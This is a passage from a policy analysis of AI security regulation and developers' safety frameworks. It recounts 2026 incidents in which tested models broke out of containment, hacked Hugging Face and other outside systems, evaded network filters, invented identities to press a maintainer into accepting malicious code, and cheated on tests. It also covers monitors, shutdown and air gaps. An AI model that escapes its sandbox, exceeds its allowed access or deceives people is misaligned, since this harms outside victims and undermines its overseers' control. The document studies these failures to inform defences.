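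California has so far done more to establish trust in developers' security than to verify it. The state can check whether a developer followed its framework if an incident or leak reveals what the developer did, but no outsider has to inspect the developer's network beforehand. Singer and colleagues recognise part of this weakness. They want the state to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment and to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also leave some basic questions open, including how detailed a framework has to be. If regulators accept a general statement about "industry-leading security", the law will add little to what companies already published voluntarily.

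The report was written by people with experience in several parts of the field, which reflects how few people write these rules. One of them, Marta Ziosi, was also a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code for AI models. Since finishing their work on it, one co-author has joined Anthropic and another has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports.

### The European Union: a voluntary code under a binding law

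The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the details. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the law. The code is optional in a different sense from the British one, because a company that declines to sign must still satisfy the law. The rules took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order its recall.

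Thirteen independent experts drafted the code over nine months with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to Booth and Woolslayer in *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies and used the consultation to argue for established security practices such as simulated attacks. Other lobbyists wanted less detail, warning that prescriptive measures would lock in practices that were still changing quickly and take resources away from companies' safety work.

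The code's security requirements go further than SB 53's. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that a provider must specify which threat actors its protection is meant to stop, including insiders. RAND's levels also specify which threat actors the protection should stop, but under the code the provider chooses them. The provider must also run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and check training data for signs of tampering.

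Another measure is to put sandboxes around models to reduce the risk of "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights to an outside system. The drafters finished this text in July 2025, a year before OpenAI's models escaped, so at least one official document had already covered the risk that a model might try to get out. But it described a somewhat different event, and a sandbox that only checked for outgoing weights would have let through the commands that Larch's successor sent to another firm's server.

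The code's assurance measures include regular independent external security reviews, so a signatory cannot rely entirely on its own judgement. The usefulness of a review depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and what kind of attacker they assume.

On the day the final text appeared, a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu called on the Commission to set up regular updates, for example every two years. On that schedule, the first revision would come in July 2027, a year after the escape from OpenAI's test.

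### The US framework for hacking tests

The US federal government has focused on what models can do and kept participation voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun. The framework took two months, which is very fast compared with NIST's overlays. But the government had still not published the text in September, so outsiders could not see which skills the tests covered or what result would cause concern.

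According to the newsletter The Default State, agencies are to seek agreements under which developers submit models for testing before release, with a 30-day window. The order expressly rules out being read as authorising mandatory permits. The newsletter argues that "voluntary" does not quite mean optional for large US developers, because of the environment they operate in. That is plausible, but anyone outside the talks would find an informal expectation hard to enforce or even describe.

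As with any test of a model's behaviour, the results would not show whether a developer's sandbox is strong enough. Testing before release also comes late, after much of the training and internal testing, when a model may already have had opportunities to reach other systems.

### Whether the rules should bind

The case for statutory powers has become stronger in Britain since the summer of 2026. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote an open letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the OpenAI incident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee then held an inquiry, which heard first from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic on 13 October, and later from four large AI companies, AISI and government officials, according to *House of Commons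 Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), appeared on 18 November, five weeks after the inquiry began.

The committee, which has members from three parties, praises AISI but considers companies' goodwill an inadequate basis for AISI's work. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a new model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anything will happen when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The last problem is the most serious, because cooperation is least reliable when it could stop a company from launching a model.

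The committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework, several of which closely match Larch's case. Nobody has to verify safety claims independently, controls on training and containment inside a company are insufficient, companies have no duty to report incidents, and the government lacks the power to halt a deployment. If a law had filled these gaps, an inspector could have examined the practice network before the test, and Larch would have had to report the break-in afterwards. The committee can only recommend such a law. The government would have to propose it, and Parliament would have to pass it.

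Supporters of voluntary practice can reply that nobody yet knows which rules would work. Statutes are hard to correct, and companies hold most of the technical knowledge. A legal duty might also change how developers behave towards AISI. AISI's director said in 2025 that developers shared models voluntarily because they wanted insight into dangers in their own software. A company that fears a penalty may share only the legal minimum and let its lawyers answer the questions. Singer and colleagues also take the risk of premature rules seriously, which is one reason they favour a law that gathers evidence first.

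The argument that voluntary guidance keeps up better with technology has less support in the record so far. California passed a binding law in less than nine months, while NIST had not published a draft of its optional overlays after 14 months. The UK code took about as long as the Californian law, and the EU's code, which gives detail to a binding law, took nine months to draft. Speed seems to depend more on how much technical detail a text contains and how many people have to agree to it than on whether it is binding. Voluntary guidance is easier to revise, but that helps only if the bodies that publish it do so.

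Several proposals try to make standards legally binding while keeping their content flexible. RAND's study of compliance sketches three options: government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, an industry consortium that would certify its members, and self-regulation with closer government support. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, proposes that a federal regulator set standards based on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could not lower standards once set, but states could make stricter ones. The scheme would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The ban on lowering standards protects against lobbying, but it would also make it harder to drop a control that turned out to be useless.

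The digital rights group EFF is wary of doomsday scenarios but shares the concern about security breaches at AI companies. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urge legislators to base any cybersecurity rules on existing best practices. Such rules would have been enough for Larch, since blocking unapproved traffic is an old and ordinary measure. They would help less with problems that have no settled practice yet, such as a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it.

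Some frontier developers now ask for security obligations themselves. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require developers, and the firms that host, deploy or use their models, to secure the systems they control. OpenAI has an interest in rules that also bind its competitors, and it wants those rules to be the same everywhere. Its position still weakens the claim that security obligations are too burdensome for frontier developers. The remaining dispute is mainly about how specific the obligations should be and who should check compliance.

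Under any of these designs, a British law would have limited reach because, as the committee notes, companies in the United States and China develop most of the advanced models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have much less influence over a test network in California. A model that escapes from such a network can reach British systems even if it isn't on sale in the UK. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on a global convention on AI safety and security, which it hopes the UK can help secure during its G20 presidency in 2027.

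## Containment: the failures of 2026 and the guidance that followed

A model under test needs a computer, some tools and a task, so containment can't rely on refusing access, as defences against intruders mostly do. The operator has to decide how much access to grant and then make sure the model can't use it to gain more.

Containment is hardest in tests of hacking ability, where most of the best-documented failures of 2026 occurred. The operator sets the model a difficult target and lets it run commands for a long time. Operators often switch off the filters that would stop a customer from using the model for an attack, because they learn little about the skill of a model that refuses the task. They are trying to bring out the model's most dangerous behaviour, with fewer safeguards than the public version has.

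### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had left the test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they expected to find the solutions to the exercises. Nobody had instructed them to attack the company.

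OpenAI's later technical report gives the sequence of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees a model using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports suspicious activity during a hacking test, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that models have taken over a piece of internal software, and they shut it down |
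| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Models reach the internet |
| 11 to 13 July | Models compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links this activity to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |

OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its models were doing. By then, Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

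The models had also used passwords that other people had left exposed online. OpenAI's update of 28 July lists four accounts on four services, apparently in addition to Hugging Face, although *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) counts four services in all. The models only read data in two of these accounts. Those affected included a customer of the technology company Modal Labs. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face corrected its description of the incident to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure.

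OpenAI had given the test environment no direct internet access, but the environment relied on software with a previously unknown flaw. Even a careful operator can miss such a flaw. The missed warnings, the focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), are harder to excuse. On 27 June staff traced the alert to models that were using shared software to pass messages and move through the network, but saw no need to stop the test. In their defence, a test of hacking skills produces suspicious activity by design, so an alarm is hard to interpret unless someone has decided beforehand which activity must end the test.

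OpenAI concluded that the guardrails it uses for customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but it had not switched them on for the test.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the company's changes. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs model-written code, and it is redesigning its networks so that one compromised component should not be enough to reach the internet. It monitors all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. When the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The alert of 27 June was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test.

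These changes took time and computing power. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers.

### An alarm without a working brake

OpenAI had another failure less than five weeks after that announcement. On 20 September, a model in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filtering and contacted a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, as Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports.

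OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The filtering gap showed that the first assumption was false. Monitoring worked, but detection was of limited use while nothing stopped the run.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On 23 October the company announced that it had resumed such training without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

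By November OpenAI had a new target for stopping a model. Its research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The 35 seconds don't include the time staff take to decide whether an alarm is real. If that takes half an hour, it accounts for 98% of the total. OpenAI also says that work now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Automatic stopping removes the delay if it works, but it failed in September.

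### Cases that surfaced later

Some victims, and even some developers, learned of incidents long after they happened. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of at least two months may matter more than those effects, because a victim who doesn't know about a breach can't check what the intruder read or change the passwords it used. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite agents hacking governments as one reason Britain's decision to set up AISI now looks shrewd.

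Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型* (程, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in which its model Claude had entered real outside systems during hacking tests. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) links to a report that three companies were breached. Also in July, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website during a test, read information and changed a database.

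Anthropic found its cases by looking for them, so the number of known incidents depends partly on which developers have searched. A developer that has reported none may have had better containment, or it may not have checked its records.

### AISI's test with open internet access

AISI had its own incident in late July, although no model escaped. It had deliberately connected its test to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge across seven models. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 actions by the agents against real people or organisations.

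In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About one in five Mythos 5 runs therefore included such an action, but this rate is a poor estimate of how often the model would behave this way elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

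The agents had been active since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. Monitoring designed for the test might have detected the behaviour days earlier.

AISI acknowledges its own part in this. In some runs, a faulty task description made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models trained to behave well. AISI also admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had reason to do so, having reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability only a week before the alarm.

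Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That is hard to reconcile with the record, because Hugging Face announced the intrusion it had suffered before OpenAI had connected it with OpenAI's own models, and AISI does not sell models.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October, reports that it has made them with help from the National Cyber Security Centre:

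- Staff must justify internet access for each test, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach.
- Monitoring follows a test while it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope.
- Test designers assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and they check that the task can be solved in the intended way.

AISI said it could now resume most of its testing. Relying on better-behaved models instead would have been risky, because in simulations AISI published in late September, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than the company's earlier models.

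### What the US agencies recommend

The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover five stages of handling an incident. Each stage matches something that went wrong in 2026:

| Stage | Practices | A failure at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; get staff and procedures ready | A flaw in supporting software let OpenAI's models reach the internet |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | AISI had no monitoring built for its test |
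| Respond | Keep and analyse evidence; shut down unwanted activity | OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July, and models were online the next day |
| Report | Coordinate with those affected; notify government; inform the public | Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach months later |

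The document also provides definitions that the field lacked. A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach limits set by its operator. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an engineer at Larch finds the forgotten internet connection an hour before the hacking test, that is a near-miss. If the model uses the connection to log in to another firm's server, Larch has a control incident and the other firm has a cybersecurity incident.

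The agencies call an event a control incident when an AI system is its source, and a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is its target. Either can happen without the other. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment causes a control incident even if it hacks nothing. If an outsider uses hidden instructions to trick an agent into an attack, the agencies don't treat this as primarily a control incident, because the agent did what someone told it to do.

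The definition is broad in two useful ways. It doesn't require an outside victim, so OpenAI's models had arguably caused a control incident by 27 June, two weeks before they compromised Hugging Face. It also covers limits that an operator only implied, so AISI's case counts even though its agents stayed inside the sandbox and had no explicit instruction to leave strangers alone. The definition is less helpful on severity, because organisations are supposed to set their own scores and the agencies leave a common scale to future work. Two developers could therefore rate the same event very differently.

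Much of the technical advice is familiar. Nine of the ten measures in the first practice cite existing guidance, mostly NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They include giving each agent only the access it needs, allowing network connections only to approved destinations, and having a way to cut off activity quickly. The exception is telling agents clearly what their task is and what is off limits. Older security guidance had little use for this measure because intruders don't follow a defender's instructions.

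Other measures apply old security principles to AI agents, a new kind of adversary. The agencies say developers should limit communication between agents, which OpenAI's models had used to share what they found. Developers should also expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, and have both people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, who might notice problems that a developer's own staff have got used to.

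### The Australian guidance

*Securing AI testing environments* (2026), dated 12 November, has a narrower scope. It comes from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, and covers tests of a model's hacking ability and tests of AI for use in cyber defence, especially where the model has tools, passwords or network access, or where the tester has reduced its safeguards. It excludes systems in everyday use. The US practices cover both training and testing, but the Australian guidance isn't written for training runs, so OpenAI's September failure would fall outside its stated purpose.

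The US agencies mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, which in practice means frontier developers and specialist evaluators. The Australian guidance is also meant for government departments and businesses of any size, such as a bank that wants to try out an AI hacking tool on a copy of its own network. The directorate writes primarily for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, presumably because they can refuse a test that isn't ready.

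Most of the recommended actions are again standard security practice: working out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, limiting permissions, and using passwords that expire quickly. Two recommendations address containment more directly. Organisations should test their emergency shutdown, which failed at OpenAI in September, and should not rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The second recommendation complements the US advice to give agents clear instructions, which may prevent some misbehaviour but can't stop a model that ignores them.

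Neither document is binding, so neither requires a developer to tell a government about an incident. But the guidance appeared within four months of the Hugging Face disclosure, much faster than a formal standard could have.

### Whether testing needs an air gap

An air gap physically separates a computer system from all other networks. Several security specialists called for one after July, because OpenAI's models had got past software restrictions in an environment the company described as highly isolated. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consultancy Accenture, told Alspach that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore", because agents will look for weaknesses in each layer of containment. Andrew Scott of the security vendor Todyl said developers should "definitely" consider stronger isolation.

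Both work for companies that sell security products or services, and a third specialist whom Alspach interviewed promoted his own firm's test centre. The technical argument is still good. A network filter protects other companies only if it has no exploitable flaws, known or undiscovered. A physical gap removes the connection that such a flaw would expose.

The main drawback is a loss of realism. As 程 points out, models need practice in searching for information, operating websites and using software, so training without these tasks would prepare them poorly for their later work. Tests also become less realistic. AISI allowed internet access partly because a human attacker would have it, and a model that looks harmless offline might do much better with the web. AISI also wanted agents to be able to download tools, but this is a weaker reason because testers can often install the tools beforehand.

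*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published by OpenAI on 23 October, describes the company's compromise, an "offline world" surrounded by several layers of isolation. Models search a large stored collection of web pages instead of the live internet. This keeps some of the realism, but a stored page can't respond like a real website, and the collection goes out of date.

It is not clear that this amounts to an air gap. The model that escaped in September was also supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but a route to the real one remained. When OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the new environment, they broke out of hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. It is much better to find these paths in a deliberate exercise than during a training run, but the environment under attack can't have been fully disconnected if they existed. According to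 EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI concluded that isolated environments alone cannot contain highly capable models, so it combines them with monitoring.

The US agencies don't insist on an air gap either. They recommend a strict list of approved connections "where possible" and a monitored gateway for any network access that a task requires. This suits work that can't be done offline, but its safety depends on the gateway itself, on the monitoring working, and on someone acting on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI's July environment already sent requests for software through an internal service, and that service had the flaw.

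An air gap would solve only some containment problems. It protects outsiders, but OpenAI's models also attacked the company's internal research systems, and agents on a disconnected cluster could still damage anything else on it. Staff also have to move software in and results out, which slows research and creates ways across the gap. A developer that uses models for everyday work on its own code can't air-gap those models.

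The case for an air gap is therefore strongest for hacking tests in which the operator has switched off a very capable model's safeguards. These tests carry the greatest risk to outsiders, and many of them run on simulated networks anyway. The remaining objection is that offline scores may understate what a model could do online. Testers could estimate the difference by giving a weaker model the same exercises with and without internet access, although the difference might be larger for a stronger model.

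## What developers say about their own security

Outsiders know about OpenAI's offline training environment because OpenAI described it. Most public information on how frontier developers protect their models also comes from the developers, in their frontier safety frameworks and in reports assessing their own compliance with those frameworks.

### How a company assesses itself

A framework links a capability threshold to a level of protection. The company tests whether its model has crossed the threshold and, if so, checks whether its defences are strong enough.

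Suppose Larch promises to protect its weights at SL3 once a model can break into a company network without human help. Larch's staff test the model on a practice network. It completes nine of the ten steps but fails the last, so they conclude that it has not crossed the threshold and keep the weights at SL2. Testers with more time or better tools might have got the model through all ten. Larch's security team would then have had to make another judgement, about whether its defences could stop a criminal syndicate.

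Real thresholds can be harder to apply. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has one for AI that automates research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also considers it crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automated research plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

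In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold (3 × 3). At double that rate, one year brings two normal years' progress, and the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9). To apply this test, Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI, which nobody can observe directly.

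### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from April 2025, has a similar structure to Anthropic's policy but makes different promises.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Help with chemical or biological weapons; possible sabotage by a misaligned model; automated research | "High" and "Critical" capability in areas such as biology and hacking |
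| Promised protection | For weapons, at least the existing "ASL-3" measures; for automated research, security research projects and closer monitoring | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, before release at High and already during development at Critical |
| Link to a RAND level | SL4, but only as a recommendation to the whole industry | None in the promise itself |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee |
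| Outside check | Yearly review of procedures; review of the substance in limited cases | No outside body can enforce the thresholds |

ASL-3 is Anthropic's own standard, not a RAND level. In its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists the security measures it planned in October 2024 for ASL-3. Access to the model weights would be temporary and require a colleague's approval, staff computers would run only approved software, and decoys such as fake weights would expose intruders. Anthropic thinks models that can automate research, or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, probably call for security of about SL4 across the industry. It does not promise to reach that level on its own.

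The outside checks in Anthropic's policy are narrow. The yearly review covers procedures, so it can show that a risk report appeared on time but not that its conclusions are right. A full external review is required only if the report covers a model past the research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't assess its conclusions. Anthropic's officers, its board or the trust that helps choose the board decide whether the cuts are that heavy. The trust can also request a review on its own initiative.

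OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is least specific about the most dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, but the Preparedness Framework still defines its approach to the most serious risks.

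The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) identifies the main gaps at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models, but the panel could not tell which internal body could stop a release independently of the executives, and it asked for an independent audit. Meta now describes risks and threats in more detail, but the panel wants it to set up a way to audit its framework. The panel also asked both Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. xAI has thresholds, but no procedure links crossing one to a release decision, so the panel considers them effectively non-binding.

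### What recent revisions changed

Anthropic made the most consequential revision in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy. The new version dropped the public commitment in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also turned SL4 from Anthropic's own commitment into a recommendation for the industry, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

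Anthropic argues that a careful developer can't make AI safe by pausing while others continue, because the companies with the weakest protection would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

The loss is smaller than it appears, because the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company could not back out of its commitments. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic kept its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report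 on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally.

Critics object that these additions leave the judgement with the company. Anthropic now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety instead of following a fixed list of controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "They decide what is a good argument." Williams and Freund also think that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework", although they became more positive about the revision as they studied it.

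A less obvious flaw in the old policy was that it gave Anthropic a reason not to admit crossing a threshold, since crossing one could force it to pause. Version 3.0 reduced that pressure, which may have made the company more candid. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its research threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document dated one day earlier said Anthropic's newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, since the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

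Anthropic could make this announcement without first having to reach SL4 or pause. Three weeks later, it did announce a six-week delay to its latest frontier model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its security progress by January. The delay is a real commercial sacrifice, but Anthropic chose its length and will decide what counts as enough progress.

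OpenAI's revisions are also mixed. In 2025 it promised separate reports on how well its safeguards work. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided the overall risk did not rise. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

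### Scoring the documents

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using an earlier proposal by one of the team. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process.

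Stelling and colleagues look for two thresholds, one for how dangerous a model is and one for how well it is protected. For example, Larch could commit that if a model completes 60% of a set of expert hacking tasks, its security must be able to stop a team of ten professional attackers with $1 million from reaching the model's weights. Someone with access to the results could check both parts. The company should also explain why this defence keeps the risk below a stated limit, leave a safety margin, and promise to pause if it can't meet the requirement.

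The frameworks fell far short of this ideal. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for risk analysis, which includes the paired thresholds, and 21% for risk treatment, which includes measures against theft and against models copying themselves outside the company. Both areas also cover other safeguards, so these figures do not measure security promises alone. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

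Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for such a young industry, so they also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. The result was 54%, three times the median score. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, although practices drawn from different companies may not all suit another company or work together there.

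The Future of Life Institute's index is broader and relies more on overall judgement. Its summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June, and seven experts graded each area, choosing their own weights. The institute then averaged the grades.

| Company | Safety framework | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ |
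| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

Both studies put Anthropic first, but they grade what companies publish or say about themselves, not how well their systems would withstand an attack, so the rankings don't independently confirm strong security. Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and warn that documented commitments may not reflect practice. None of the institute's 37 indicators measures whether an intruder could reach the weights; the closest is whether a company runs a bug bounty. A company with a badly guarded server could therefore do well in either study if its policy was detailed, and a vague policy would lead to a poor result even if the company's defences were excellent.

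The scores are also becoming dated. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy before version 3.0, and the institute stopped collecting evidence before the containment failures of July. The scores are still useful for judging whether a company has made commitments specific enough to break. xAI's framework does poorly by that standard, though its network security may be good.

### Where the companies stand today

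*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 Substack essay, gives the clearest public estimate of actual security. It puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, a level not designed to stop attacks by states. The essay cites RAND's definition of SL3 but no test or inspection, so the estimate is an informed opinion. It also gives a single level for all the companies and all their assets.

Some published details support the estimate. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes a system that lets only approved software run, which the essay counts as an SL4 measure. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, but it does not enforce the limit in hardware, which SL4 requires. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but it has published less about them. A developer that has only a few SL4 measures does not meet SL4, because an attacker can go around them.

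Other evidence in the essay points to weaker security. In March 2026 a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through a contractor's access. None of these incidents involved theft of model weights, but they suggest that basic mistakes may be as much of a problem as missing advanced controls.

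### Judging one's own case

The main objection to self-assessment is that a company can write its own threshold, judge its own model against it and then truthfully report that it complies. At Larch, staff could set the threshold slightly above what the current model can do, or reinterpret "without human help" after seeing the results. They could do either without being dishonest, because people who have worked on a model for a year, and who own shares whose value depends on its release, may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

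Anthropic released its first models under ASL-3 protections in May 2025. The same month, it dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that these models were dangerous mainly if large numbers of people got around their filters, and that the few employees able to steal one added little to the risk. This is a reasonable argument, although the timing of the change was awkward. RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, so Anthropic's written standard may now require less protection against insiders than SL3 does.

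Anthropic's tests of its models once ran three days past a three-month deadline. The company disclosed the delay and judged that it posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company makes such a change to fix a bad rule or to excuse its failure to meet the rule.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its upcoming model Astra. Its framework required safeguards during the development of any model at that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. The framework had proved too vague, so revising it was sensible, but the company was changing its rules just as a model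 was approaching the highest threshold in them.

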